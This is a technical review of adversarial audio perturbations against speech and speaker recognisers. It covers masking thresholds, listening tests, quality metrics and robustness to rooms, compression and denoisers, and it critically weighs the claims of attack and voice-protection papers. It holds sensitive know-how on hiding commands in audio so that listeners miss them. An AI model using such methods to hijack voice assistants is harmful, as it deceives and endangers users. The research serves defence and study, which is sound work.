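| I-MEP | 3.77 | 38.1 | 44.04% | 42.64% | 42.37% |

All six attacks reduce the recognisers' performance almost to guessing, so there is little room for one attack to beat another. I-MEP's largest lead over the best unmasked attack is 0.56 percentage points, on ResNetSE34-L. On ECAPA-TDNN it is level with I-FGSM and behind plain FGSM. Park and Kim give no margins of error. They also don't explain a surprising result, which is that FGSM has the same rate to two decimal places on two different networks, as does MEP. In the introduction, they claim 20% higher attack success rates than conventional methods and robust performance in noisy environments, but their results support neither claim.

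The error rates show that the attack is almost as effective when it cannot alter most bins. This is useful for hiding noise because it suggests that a white-box attack on these recognisers does not need to alter the weak bins.

The sound quality figures are better evidence for the energy mask. In the fairest comparisons, between attacks that take the same number of steps, the mask raises PESQ from 2.61 to 3.68 with one step and from 3.27 to 3.77 with 20. But Park and Kim's claim that the masked attacks consistently outperform the others is too strong, because single-step MEP scores slightly lower than MI-FGSM on PESQ and 1 dB lower on SNR.

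The abstract reports a 26.68% PESQ advantage over FGSM and I-FGSM, comparing the average of MEP and I-MEP with the average of those two attacks. The comparison leaves out MI-FGSM, the best unmasked attack, and I-MEP's PESQ is only 2% higher than MI-FGSM's. Nobody tried combining MI-FGSM with the mask, although this is possible.

Part of the improvement may come simply from less noise. If an attack spreads its noise energy evenly across the bins, closing 74.3% of them at random raises the SNR by 5.9 dB. The observed gains are 6.3 dB with one step and 4.3 dB with 20. A random mask that closes the same share of bins would have shown how much the choice of bins matters.

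There is some indirect evidence that MEP's mask helps hide the noise, because MEP's PESQ is 0.41 higher than I-FGSM's at almost the same SNR. MI-FGSM weakens this evidence, because it uses no mask and reaches the same PESQ as MEP with an SNR only 1 dB higher. Park and Kim report no listening test.

### Energy mask and masking threshold compared

An example shows where the energy mask and the masking threshold differ. Suppose a frame has a peak of 70 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is also the reference level, so the mask closes every bin below 50 dB. The frame also contains 45 dB of speech at 1,100 Hz and a second peak of 55 dB at 5,000 Hz. In a later pause, the background noise reaches 10 dB at 3,000 Hz.

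| Bin | Level in the recording | Energy mask | Masking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 70 dB | open | 61.6 dB |
| 1,100 Hz | 45 dB | closed | 51.8 dB |
| 5,000 Hz | 55 dB | open | 43.9 dB |
| 3,000 Hz, in the pause | 10 dB | closed | 1.1 dB |

The energy mask allows no noise in the bin at 1,100 Hz because the speech there is weak. But the strong peak only 0.62 Bark below can hide noise of up to almost 52 dB in this bin, more than the level of the speech there. The mask leaves this capacity unused because it does not account for neighbouring bins. HASP's rule of concentrating noise around the loudest components would use that capacity.

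At 5,000 Hz the error is more serious. The bin is open, and the mask doesn't limit how strong the noise there may be. The only limit is the attack's general cap, which is the same for every open bin. The speech hides noise of up to about 44 dB, so anything stronger should be audible even in a "high-energy" bin.

Equal steps in energy make this worse. If a step adds 20 dB of noise at 1,000 Hz, the same change in energy adds about 35 dB at 5,000 Hz, because the speech there is 15 dB weaker. The noise is then 42 dB below the masking threshold at 1,000 Hz but only 9 dB below it at 5,000 Hz. Doubling the amplitude of the noise twice would make it audible at 5,000 Hz while it was still well below the threshold at 1,000 Hz.

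The mask is right about the pause, which is probably its greatest benefit.

Because one reference level applies to the whole recording, the mask may close every bin in the last word of a sentence if the speaker says it 25 dB more quietly than the rest. The word would still mask noise at its own peaks if the noise were also 25 dB weaker. An "s" can have the same problem, because its bins may fall below the cut-off set by the loud vowels.

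### Letting the noise follow the speech

Noise that gets louder and quieter with the speech avoids the problem at 5,000 Hz. The high-frequency noise in *Perceptible or Not?* works this way, although it is random rather than computed to fool a model. Its power in each frame is proportional to the average energy of the speech from 6,000 Hz upwards. The researchers' equation, as printed, multiplies the speech by the noise, which would also delete everything below 6,000 Hz. But the text describes injecting noise, so they must have meant to add it.

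They used two settings, labelled 20 dB and 10 dB. The 20 dB setting did less damage to sound quality, so the numbers seem to be how far the noise is below the speech. By the formulas used earlier, the masking threshold at 6,000 Hz is 5.5 dB below a noise-like masker and 11.4 dB below a tonal one. An "s" is noise-like, so it should hide the noise at both settings, at least in bins where its energy is not far below the average for the band.

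Even at the stronger setting, the accuracy of two programs that trace fake speech to its source fell by only 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points. In another test, the researchers stored the recordings with 10 bits per sample instead of the usual 16 and added a little random noise before rounding. This lowered accuracy by 29.9 and 48.2 points.

The reduction to 10 bits adds noise that is about equally strong at all frequencies and times, so it fills the bins that contain almost no speech. Its large effect fits the earlier argument that models react most strongly to noise in nearly empty bins. If so, energy-adaptive embedding avoids the bins where noise is most effective. The comparison is rough, because the high-frequency noise also covered only a quarter of the spectrum. Park and Kim's attack did not seem to need the weak bins, but it had the advantage of following the recognisers' gradients.

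Research on watermarking offers a way to make computed noise follow the speech. A watermark is a faint signal that lets a detector recognise a recording later, so it has to stay inaudible too. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduces AudioSeal, a neural network trained to add such a signal. One part of its training loss divides both the speech and the watermark into tiles, each covering a short stretch of time and a band of frequencies. For every tile i it computes

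lᵢ = loudness of the watermark − loudness of the speech

The loudness values come from a broadcasting standard. The loss is a weighted sum of the differences, with weights from a softmax function:

loss = Σ wᵢ lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The softmax gives most of the weight to the tiles where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech. If the differences enter it in decibels, a tile that is 3 dB worse than another gets about 20 times the weight. Training therefore focuses on those tiles and puts little weight on tiles where the watermark is already inaudible. This is an advantage over a penalty that averages the excess over all bins. The same loss could work for adversarial perturbations, because it needs only the original speech and the added sound.

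AudioSeal's loss still treats each tile separately. *XAttnMark* (2025), a later watermarking study, objects that this loss is too coarse because it misses how a sound in one tile masks a sound in another. The energy mask shows the same fault at 1,100 Hz. *XAttnMark* also argues that loudness differences alone give the network too little guidance about where to put the watermark.

Their replacement treats the strongest tiles in each frequency band as maskers. It draws a region around each masker that extends to lower and higher frequencies and to earlier and later times, with a separate distance in each direction. Masking counts only where the masker's effect is stronger than the energy already in the tile. The loss then measures how much the watermark changes each tile and weights tiles differently. With maskers and spreading over both frequency and time, the method is again close to a masking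 threshold and includes most of the parts that the energy shortcut was supposed to avoid.

### Strong bins and denoisers

Besides making the noise harder to hear, putting it where the speech is strong helps it survive denoisers and filters, which tend to remove weak components. *MUTE* favours high-energy regions mainly to survive this processing. It protects recordings from programs that animate a photograph to match a voice, by making the lips in the resulting video move out of step with the speech.

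MUTE builds a mask M from the spectrum of the clean recording. A bin gets a weight of 1 if its amplitude is at or above the 25th percentile and its frequency is between 80 and 7,600 Hz. All other bins get smaller weights, whose values the researchers do not specify. During the search, the program adds a penalty for noise in the bins with low weights:

penalty = ‖δ − ISTFT(M × STFT(δ))‖²

STFT and ISTFT are the short-time Fourier transform and its inverse. The formula multiplies the perturbation's spectrum by the mask, turns the result back into sound and measures how much the perturbation has changed. Noise in a bin with a weight of 1 adds nothing to the penalty, while with a weight of 0.5, about a quarter of its energy counts.

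Under MUTE's rule, roughly three quarters of the bins between 80 and 7,600 Hz count as "high-energy", while Park and Kim's mask closes about three quarters of all bins. A bin qualifies under MUTE if it is stronger than the weakest quarter of the recording. As a result, many faint bins above 4,000 Hz can receive noise without a penalty, even during vowels. If pauses make up more than a quarter of the recording, some of their bins will qualify too. The rule also treats very strong and moderately strong bins alike. It therefore approximates masking much more loosely than a cut-off 20 dB below the reference.

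The researchers tested the penalty by changing its weight, λ. The table gives the SyncNet score, an automatic measure of how well the lips match the sound. Lower scores mean better protection, and unprotected recordings score 5.66. The third column shows scores after reducing the sampling rate to 8 kHz and raising it again, and the fourth shows scores after processing the recording with the Demucs network.

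| Penalty weight λ | Unprocessed | Resampled | After Demucs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 3.18 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2.91 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.93 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 3.02 | 1.68 |

With λ = 5, the value the researchers chose, the score improves by 0.16 on unprocessed recordings, by 0.26 after resampling and by 0.28 after Demucs. As intended, the penalty helps somewhat more after processing meant to remove the noise. But the effect is modest, and most of the protection after Demucs does not depend on the penalty.

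The test does not measure sound quality, so it cannot show whether the penalty makes the noise harder to hear. MUTE had the highest PESQ of the seven attacks in its main comparison, at 2.52 on one collection of recordings and 2.94 on another. But the researchers had adjusted the other attacks' caps to give comparable quality, and the attacks differ in much more than the mask.

Quality falls as the cap on changes to sample values rises. MUTE limits the change to any sample to 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 131 on the 16-bit scale. Halving that cap raises PESQ from 2.52 to 2.95 but worsens the SyncNet score from 1.33 to 1.90. Raising the cap to 0.01 lowers PESQ to 1.95. The penalty steers noise away from the weakest bins in all three cases, but it does not make up for allowing more noise.

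## What listeners hear in tests

A masking threshold only predicts what people will hear, so it needs checking with listeners. Qin and colleagues checked theirs in 2019 with three tasks, and the results depended a lot on what they asked listeners.

### One perturbation, three questions

Qin and colleagues drew 100 recordings at random from the 1,000 they had perturbed. For each, they also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ignores masking, to make a version aimed at the same wrong sentence. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each person 20 questions of one kind. They asked listeners to wear headphones and let them replay the clips. A few questions had obvious answers, and the researchers removed three people who got these wrong.

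| Answer | Nothing added | Masked noise | Carlini and Wagner's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears background noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picks the original as the more natural of two clips | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |
| Hears a difference between two clips | 15% | 24% | 76% |

The rows are hard to compare because listeners who hear nothing unusual still give these answers at different rates. A rough correction treats every answer as either a real detection or a guess. If g is the rate with nothing added, r the rate with the perturbation, and h the share of trials in which listeners really heard it, then

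r = h + (1 − h) g, so h = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Across the three tasks, h is 58%, 64% and 72% for Carlini and Wagner's noise, and 5%, 32% and 11% for the masked noise. Hearing is not all-or-nothing, so the exact values mean little, but listeners clearly detected the masked noise far more often in the second task than in the other two.

The single-clip task most closely resembles a real attack. Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 19% and 23%, which supports the claim that the noise goes unnoticed. A real victim would probably notice even less, because nobody has asked them to listen for noise.

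A difference that is not significant may still be real. If Qin and colleagues divided the listeners evenly between the tasks and the clips evenly between the three kinds, each percentage is based on about 170 answers. The margin of error on the difference is then about 9 points, so the masked noise could have raised the rate by as much as 13 points, still far below the 47 points for Carlini and Wagner's noise.

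In the second task, listeners knew that one of the two clips was a modified version of the other, and they picked the original in 66% of 170 answers. If they had been unable to tell the clips apart, they would have picked it about half the time, and guessing would rarely have produced more than 58%. The result refutes the claim that the clips are indistinguishable. By Qin and colleagues' own definition, the perturbations are not imperceptible, although the researchers describe the study as verifying that they are imperceptible.

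Listeners caught the masked noise more often in the second task, where they had to choose one of two clips, than in the third, where they judged whether two clips were identical. Qin and colleagues nonetheless call the third task the most difficult. Listeners likely did worse on it because people who are unsure whether two clips differ tend to answer that they are identical. When they have to choose one, even a vague impression can lead them to the right answer. In the third task, listeners called 76% of masked pairs identical, compared with 85% of truly identical pairs, which therefore makes the noise look better hidden than it was.

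The averages also don't show who heard the noise. If a third of the listeners always heard it and the rest always guessed, listeners would pick the original about 67% of the time. The result would be the same if everyone heard the noise in a third of the clips and guessed on the others. The difference matters to a speaker who wants to publish a protected recording, because in the second case they could solve the problem by checking each clip.

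Listeners were about 3% better at telling perturbed clips from clean ones in the second half of their 20 questions than in the first. This small but statistically significant improvement came from a few minutes' exposure. People can evidently learn what this kind of noise sounds like, and someone who hears many protected recordings may get better at recognizing it than these listeners did.

Listeners' answers also depend on the other clips in the test. When Qin and colleagues repeated the single-clip task with louder perturbations designed to survive playback in a room, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19%. They suggest that the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. The rate at which listeners report noise in perturbed clips therefore means little without the rate for clean clips from the same session.

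### Understanding the words and rating the sound

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproofed chamber. In the first, 22 people typed what they heard in 21 clips. Nine clips were originals, nine were successful attacks, and three contained only the difference between an original and its perturbed version. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, and the sentences, from the *Wall Street Journal*, were hard. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacks.

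No listener recognised any speech in the clips that contained only the difference between the original and altered audio. When listeners transcribed the attack clips, their text matched the hidden commands only in short, common words such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original sentences. The test is good evidence that listeners can't make out the hidden command and can still understand the original sentence, but it doesn't show whether they heard noise.

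The second test used MUSHRA, a standard procedure for rating sound quality. Listeners compare several versions of a recording with the labelled original and rate each from 0 to 100. One of these versions is the original again, unlabelled, and another is a deliberately poor version called the anchor. Schönherr and colleagues used their attack without hearing thresholds as the anchor. The other versions came from attacks that allowed the noise to exceed the thresholds by 0, 20 or 40 dB. The test had nine sets, three each of speech, music and birdsong.

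The procedure excludes listeners who too often rate the hidden original below 90 points or the anchor above 90, which removed three of the 30. The rule is meant to catch careless listeners, but a careful listener who cannot hear the noise would break it too. The results therefore lean slightly towards people with sharp hearing, which is the safer bias for a test of audibility.

Listeners gave the hidden original 100 points in almost all cases and rated the anchor lowest in every set. The attacks with thresholds scored significantly higher than the anchor, so masking helped, but they usually scored below the original. Listeners often rated them about as highly as the original in only one of the nine sets, a recording of birdsong. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would have no original to compare with, but this limits the claim to the noise going unnoticed.

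### A second study with the same questions

Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends much the same questions that Qin et al. had asked. Participants took the survey in a web browser on their own phones or computers. About two-thirds wore headphones, and 92% were between 21 and 40 years old. The comparison attack limited the perturbation's total energy but did not account for masking.

Listeners called 82% of the originals clean, compared with 36% of the masked clips and 14% of the unmasked ones. They called 90% of identical pairs identical, compared with 44% of pairs with a masked clip and none of the pairs with an unmasked one. When they had to pick the original, they were right 80% of the time for either attack. In the next table, the results of both studies have the same correction for guessing.

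| Noise heard, after correction | Masked, Qin and colleagues | Masked, Ettenhofer and colleagues | Unmasked, Qin and colleagues | Unmasked, Ettenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | 5% | 56% | 58% | 83% |
| Picking the original | 32% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Same or different | 11% | 51% | 72% | 100% |

Listeners in this study noticed the masked noise in every clip, but they preferred it to unmasked noise. When they ranked four versions of a clip by quality, with 1 as the best, the masked version had an average rank of 1.18 and the unmasked version 2.58. They also transcribed every version correctly. One listener picked out the word "please" from a sentence hidden in an unmasked clip.

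Several differences may explain why the noise was so much easier to hear than in Qin and colleagues' study. The two groups attacked different recognisers, and the penalty they both used may have left different amounts of noise above the threshold. Ettenhofer and colleagues' more detailed hearing model also sets higher limits near noise-like maskers. The sound player in their survey may also have displayed a small picture of each clip's waveform, so some participants may have seen noise in the pauses. Each percentage rests on 50 answers, from 25 people who heard two clips of each kind per question, but chance cannot explain a gap as large as that between 5% and 56%.

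Masking lowered the SNR from 22.7 dB to 7.1 dB in Ettenhofer and colleagues' figures, though their abstract says the SNR improved. The abstract also says that masking improved the listening results but raised the word error rate. The figures show no loss of accuracy. The program found a working perturbation for 95.5% of recordings and targets with masking and for 94.5% without it. Neither version worked once a simulated room had altered the sound.

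### Voice protection since 2025

Recent voice-protection papers mostly ask listeners about quality. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects recordings against cloning services that transcribe the speech themselves before learning the voice. Its perturbation misleads both steps, and the program penalises noise above the masking threshold. Thirty-six volunteers rated three protected clips for naturalness and similarity to the original. The mean opinion score (MOS), the average of such ratings on a scale up to 5, was 3.52 for the protected clips and 4.79 for the originals.

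A drop of 1.27 points far exceeds the margins of error of about 0.2, so the volunteers must have heard a difference. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the noise escapes human hearing. Elsewhere they aim only for the recording to stay usable, and a score above 3 is reasonable evidence for that. The volunteers took an average of 200 seconds to complete a questionnaire with 22 clips, including the synthetic ones. That is about nine seconds per clip, which left little time for careful comparison.

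*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects live speech from transcription without using a masking threshold. A neural network compresses the speech into a set of numbers, the system perturbs them, and the network turns them back into sound. Forty-nine people aged 18 to 30 with normal hearing rated 25 clips on a scale of 1 to 5. The new method scored 2.91, and three older methods scored between 1.16 and 1.56. This is a large improvement, but the older methods set a low standard because each adds the same perturbation to every recording. A score of 2.91 still suggests that listeners heard the change easily.

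Some of the newest studies used no listeners. Xu's 2026 paper reports scores labelled "MOS" (mean opinion score), but they come from NISQA, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings from the audio alone. Park and Kim's paper and the main text of Zhu and colleagues' paper also don't include a test of whether people notice the noise.

### What SNR, PESQ and STOI compute

SNR compares the power of the speech with the power of the difference between the original and altered audio, usually over the whole recording. It doesn't reflect when the difference occurs or at which frequencies, and both determine whether speech masks it. SNR and listeners' ratings can therefore conflict. The clearest example is Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, where the masked noise had about 37 times the power of the unmasked noise, yet listeners ranked the audio with masked noise higher in quality and called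 it clean more than twice as often.

SNR can also be low when the change is inaudible. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording leaves it sounding the same, but the difference from the original has twice the amplitude of the speech, so the SNR is −6 dB. Small shifts in timing or phase have similar effects. This probably explains why an older protection method called AttackVC has both the worst SNR, −2.5 dB, and the best PESQ, 3.89, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. AttackVC does not add its perturbation directly to the waveform, and rebuilding a waveform from a spectrum tends to change the phases.

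PESQ was made for telephone networks, and the International Telecommunication Union adopted it as a standard in 2001. The algorithm first lines up the original and the altered recording in time and level. It then computes spectra in short frames, groups the frequencies into bands on the Bark scale and converts the energy in each band to an estimate of loudness. Next it compares the two recordings cell by cell. Small differences count as zero, which allows for masking in a simple way. The rest go into two averages, D for all differences and A for a version that gives added sound more weight than missing sound. The score is

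PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 D − 0.0309 A

This gives values between −0.5 and 4.5. (Many programs convert the result to a later scale from about 1 to 4.6, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

PESQ reflects hearing better than SNR does, but it predicts listeners' average opinion of quality, so two recordings can both rate highly and still be easy to tell apart. Its designers fitted it to ratings of faults such as lost data and distortion from speech coding, and adversarial perturbations may sound quite different. The original version also imitates a telephone handset, so it largely ignores the hiss above 4,000 Hz that vowels do not mask. A later wideband version extends to 7,000 Hz.

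Zhang and colleagues played volunteers recordings with their untargeted perturbation. This perturbation has a PESQ of 1.95, which suggests poor quality, but the volunteers' average rating was 3.52, between "fair" and "good" on the usual five-point scale. The comparison is loose, because the PESQ figure covers a whole collection of recordings and the volunteers heard only three. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that human hearing agrees with the calculated measures.

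Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) divides the original and altered recordings into 15 frequency bands and tracks the level in each. For every stretch of about 0.4 seconds, it correlates the altered recording's levels with the original's in each band, then averages the correlations over all bands and stretches.

STOI is a poor measure of audibility. Before the comparison, the algorithm discards all frames in which the original is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame, which removes most pauses. Its highest band ends at about 4,300 Hz. It therefore misses noise in most pauses and noise at 6,000 Hz, which are among the hardest kinds to hide. The scores of 0.89 to 0.95 that Xu reports for protected recordings suggest that people would understand the words, but a loud hiss above 4,300 Hz would not have lowered them.

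Learned predictors such as NISQA also have errors. In Jin and colleagues' main test, NISQA scored the protected clips at 2.45, while listeners rated them 2.91. In a live test with a loudspeaker and microphone, the NISQA score was too high, at 3.54 against the listeners' 3.12, and NISQA ranked two of the older methods in the wrong order. NISQA and PESQ scores can also conflict. On recordings protected against the cloning system TriAAN-VC, AntiFake's 1,000-step version scores higher than Xu's method on NISQA (2.98 to 2.86) but lower on PESQ (2.03 to 2.36).

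### Which norm follows hearing best

Most attacks that ignore masking limit a norm of the perturbation, a single number for its size. The Lp norm of a perturbation with samples δ₁, δ₂ and so on is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lp norm of the noise is the square root of its total energy. As p grows, the largest sample dominates, and the limit, L∞, is the absolute value of that sample, which Carlini and Wagner capped.

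Zhang and colleagues add an L2 penalty to their masking penalty. They justify it with a study by Duan and colleagues that, by their account, found L2 correlates best with human perception among the Lp norms. That result is plausible because a cap on the largest sample treats a single click like a continuous hiss of the same peak amplitude, whereas L2 distinguishes them.

L2 is the best of the Lp norms, but for a given recording it carries the same information as SNR, which equals 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), and so shares its limitations. No Lp norm changes when the samples of the perturbation are shuffled, even though shuffling could turn a low rumble under a vowel into a hiss that runs through the pauses.

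Ettenhofer and colleagues' unmasked attack used the L2 norm, so their listening test compares L2 directly with a masking threshold. The masked perturbations sounded better, even though their L2 norm was about six times as large on average. Zhang and colleagues removed the L2 and masking penalties only together, so their results cannot show whether an L2 penalty adds anything to masking. Removing both lowered the SNR from 18.5 to 12.9 dB and PESQ from 1.95 to 1.54.

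### What a sound test of inaudibility would need

All these studies leave some doubt about what sound reached the listeners' ears. Qin and colleagues asked listeners to wear headphones but could not see whether they did. A loudspeaker in an ordinary room adds background noise and echoes that can cover a faint perturbation. Online studies can check for headphones by playing tones that nearly cancel over loudspeakers but not over headphones. Playback level matters as much, and none of the three studies of masked attacks reports it.

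The listeners' hearing is also largely unknown. Qin and colleagues collected no personal information, not even age. Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants were mostly young, which makes their test stricter. Since even normal hearing varies so much, a test should measure each listener's hearing and report individual results as well as the average. It should also include trained listeners, as audio engineers do when they test codecs, because the learning effect in Qin and colleagues' study suggests that practice would matter here.

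To support the claim that nobody can tell two recordings apart, a test should give listeners every advantage. They should hear examples of the noise beforehand, with feedback, and be able to switch between the two recordings at will. They should have to choose between the recordings, because a forced choice picks up faint impressions that a yes-or-no question misses. The clips should come at random from a large collection and include pauses, vowels and hissing consonants. Zhang and colleagues' test used three clips, which is too few because the amount of noise that can be hidden varies so much between recordings.

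The researchers should also decide in advance the highest detection rate they would accept, and then show that the true rate is lower. Suppose they accept that listeners hear the noise in up to 10% of pairs, which corresponds to 55% correct choices. If the noise is inaudible, they need about 620 answers for an 80% chance of ruling out 55% at the usual level of confidence. That is 31 people judging 20 pairs each, and somewhat more in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With 50 answers, as in Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, even a score of exactly 50% would be consistent with listeners hearing the noise in over a fifth of the pairs.

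The weaker claim, that people do not notice the noise, needs a different test. Each listener should hear a clip once, at normal volume, while doing a task that requires attention to the words. The researchers should wait until afterwards to ask whether anything sounded odd, and they should ask the same question of a second group that heard the original clip.

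## What survives playback, compression and denoising

The masked perturbations of Qin and colleagues fooled the recogniser every time when the recordings were fed into it directly as digital files. When the researchers added simulated room echoes, the success rate fell to 0%.

Outside the laboratory, recordings rarely reach a machine unchanged. An attack on a voice assistant has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. A protected recording posted online usually goes through the website's compression, and anyone who wants to clone the voice can run a denoiser on it first.

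### Why faint noise is fragile

A room adds a great many echoes to a sound, each a delayed and weaker copy. Let r be the room's impulse response, which is what the microphone would pick up from a single click. A recording x then arrives as

y[n] = r[0] x[n] + r[1] x[n−1] + r[2] x[n−2] + …

Echoes mix earlier sounds into each new sample. The reverberation time is how long the echoes take to fall by 60 dB. If it is 0.5 seconds, they are only 12 dB weaker after 100 ms, when the speaker may already be on the next sound. The perturbation was computed to shift the recogniser's features in a particular way in each frame, and the echoes mix those shifts together.

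The speech and the noise pass through the same room, which changes both by roughly the same amount in each time-frequency bin. Noise that was below the masking threshold in the file will therefore mostly stay below it in the room. The room can make the attack fail without making the noise easier to hear.

Lossy compression is a more direct threat, because the encoder uses a model of hearing much like the attacker's. An MP3 encoder rounds the strength of each frequency component to a multiple of some step, and it makes the steps coarser where the speech will mask the error. If the steps are evenly spaced and the error is allowed to reach the masking threshold, each step is about 3.5 times the amplitude of noise at the threshold. A perturbation at the threshold moves a component by 0.29 of a step, which changes the stored value about 29% of the time. A perturbation 12 dB below the threshold,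 the safety margin that Schwarzer and colleagues used, changes it about 7% of the time. The rest of the time, the encoder stores the same value it would have stored for clean speech. Components weaker than half a step become zero, along with any perturbation in them. At high bit rates, the steps are finer and more of the perturbation survives.

Denoisers remove weak components because those components are unlikely to be speech. Spectral gating, a simple method, turns down every bin below an estimate of the background noise. This removes noise in the pauses but leaves noise in the same bin as a strong harmonic, so MUTE steers its perturbation away from weak bins. Neural denoisers learn what clean speech looks like and can also repair the strong bins.

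### Training for simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues accounted for echoes when optimizing the perturbation. A simulator computed impulse responses from a room's size, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. At each step, the program drew one of 1,000 simulated rooms at random, applied its echoes to the perturbed recording and adjusted the perturbation to make the attack work on the resulting audio. This is called expectation over transformation because it reduces the average loss over many possible distortions.

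The program first searched for a small perturbation that worked in one random room. It then raised the cap on sample values by 300 and continued until the perturbation worked in each of ten randomly drawn rooms. That increase is large, since the perturbation in the earlier example of a vowel and a pause peaked at 282.

A last stage added the penalty for noise above the masking threshold and lowered the requirement to fooling the recogniser in eight rooms out of ten. After this stage, 81% of the robust perturbations met the requirement.

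The researchers tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms and repeated their listening tests. The table shows the share of clips in which listeners reported noise when they heard one clip at a time. The bracketed figures for clean and masked-only clips come from the earlier session, which included no robust perturbations.

| Recording | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners reporting noise |
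|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 6% (19%) |
| Masked only | 0% | (23%) |
| Robust, no masking | 63% | 100% |
| Robust, refined with masking | 50% | 83% |

The description is unclear about whether the 50% covers only the recordings that the program could refine. If it does, the success rate over all the robust perturbations is about 40%.

Masking still helped, since listeners who compared the two robust versions directly found the refined one less distorted 91% of the time. But they also picked the clean original over the refined version in 89% of pairs, compared with 66% for noise that was only masked. After the earlier correction for guessing, listeners heard the refined noise in about four-fifths of the trials in both tasks.

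Masked noise scored 0% in these rooms, but so did Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which listeners heard much more often. Neither attack included echoes in its search, so the result mainly shows that a perturbation has to be prepared for rooms, not that masked noise fails because it is faint. In the listening tests, that preparation made the perturbations easier to hear.

Qin and colleagues also claim that a louder perturbation can always be made more robust. Their evidence is that raising the extra allowance from 300 to 400 increased the success rate from 63.0% to 64.6%, too small a change to support "always". They acknowledge that even their robust perturbations do not fully work when a real loudspeaker plays them.

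### Real loudspeakers

Szurley and Kolter claim that their attacks are robust when played over a loudspeaker in several environments and virtually imperceptible to listeners. They trained with simulated rooms and limited the perturbation to 100 to 7,500 Hz to suit ordinary equipment. They then played the recordings in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes.

The paper's error rates for a single loudspeaker are hard to interpret as successes. At playback levels between 60 and 70 dBA (decibels weighted for the ear's sensitivity), the average word error rate was 3.0 or 4.0, depending on how the recogniser turned its output into text. These figures cannot be percentages. In a separate test with two loudspeakers, one playing the speech and the other the perturbation, three of four trials had no errors and the average was 0.5, so the fourth trial must have had a rate of 2.0. That is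 too low to be a percentage, because a single wrong word in a target as short as "open the door" gives 33%. Under the paper's formula, 3.0 means three errors for every word of the target, which happens when the recogniser outputs a different, longer sentence.

The clear successes are the three trials with two loudspeakers placed 10 cm apart and 15 cm from the microphone. Even these depended on a language model that corrected the recogniser's spelling. Without it, the average error rate in the same test was 5.

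The claim that the noise is virtually imperceptible is based on the PESQ score of 4.0 mentioned earlier. That score is for digital files made without the room simulation. Szurley and Kolter give no score for the recordings they played, and they ran no tests with human listeners.

Ettenhofer and colleagues tested playback in a small office. At each step, their program used a neural network to generate eight new simulated rooms, and added a little random noise and a random delay. This worked fairly well in simulation, where the version with both masking and room training had a word error rate of 2.9% for the target "Please open the door" but 55% for the hardest of the four sentences.

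In the office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, the error rate was 95% with room training alone and 97% with masking added. (A table in the paper seems to have these columns in the wrong order, so these figures follow the text.) The recogniser often transcribed single words of the target but never the whole sentence. With room training alone, the error rate rose to 98% at two metres and 99% at three.

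The results improved when the simulated rooms had nearly the same reverberation time as the office, between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. The recogniser then output "Please open the door" in 8.4% of plays, and nearly half of these successes came from two of the 50 recordings. This version did not use masking. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out something important, such as how loudspeakers and microphones colour the sound.

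| | Qin and colleagues | Szurley and Kolter | Ettenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 100 simulated rooms | Anechoic chamber | Small office |
| Target | Full sentences | "Open the door" | Four sentences of 4 to 9 words |
| Exact target with masking | About 50% | 3 of 4 trials, two loudspeakers | 0% |
| Evidence on audibility | Noise reported in 83% of clips | PESQ of other files | Noise reported in 94% of clips |

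These results are consistent. The best physical result came from a short target, a very short distance and a room with almost no echoes, and nobody listened to the recordings. Both groups that asked listeners found that masked noise became plainly audible once the program also had to account for room acoustics. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, people called 36% of the clips made with masking alone clean, but only 6% of those made with both masking and room training.

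Other attacks have worked over the air by using noise that was louder or resembled other sounds. According to Qin and colleagues, Yakura and Sakuma succeeded with phrases of two or three words, but one of their perturbations was stronger than the original audio. Ettenhofer and colleagues describe *Metamorph*, which reportedly worked at up to six metres and used noise meant to resemble natural sounds such as birdsong.

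### Protected voices after processing

Voice protection has an easier goal than these attacks, because any damage that spoils a clone is enough. But the protection also has to last, because once a recording is public, anyone can try to clean it with every available method, including those invented later.

Zhang and colleagues tested E2E-VGuard against various kinds of processing by training cloning systems on protected recordings. They measured the cloned speech's word error rate, which shows how garbled it is, and its speaker similarity to the original voice. A similarity of 1 means the voices are identical, and they treat anything below 0.25 as a different speaker. The table gives results for their untargeted perturbation and two cloning systems, with the word error rate first in each cell.

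| Processing before cloning | VITS | GPT-SoVITS |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no processing | 7.8% / 0.71 | 3.4% / 0.69 |
| Protected, no processing | 96.7% / 0.11 | 69.1% / 0.07 |
| MP3 compression | 82.4% / 0.13 | 41.9% / 0.15 |
| Conversion to a mel spectrogram and back | 55.6% / 0.12 | 35.2% / 0.16 |
| Spectral gating | 51.0% / 0.22 | 32.0% / 0.25 |
| Neural denoiser | 34.1% / 0.26 | 23.1% / 0.24 |

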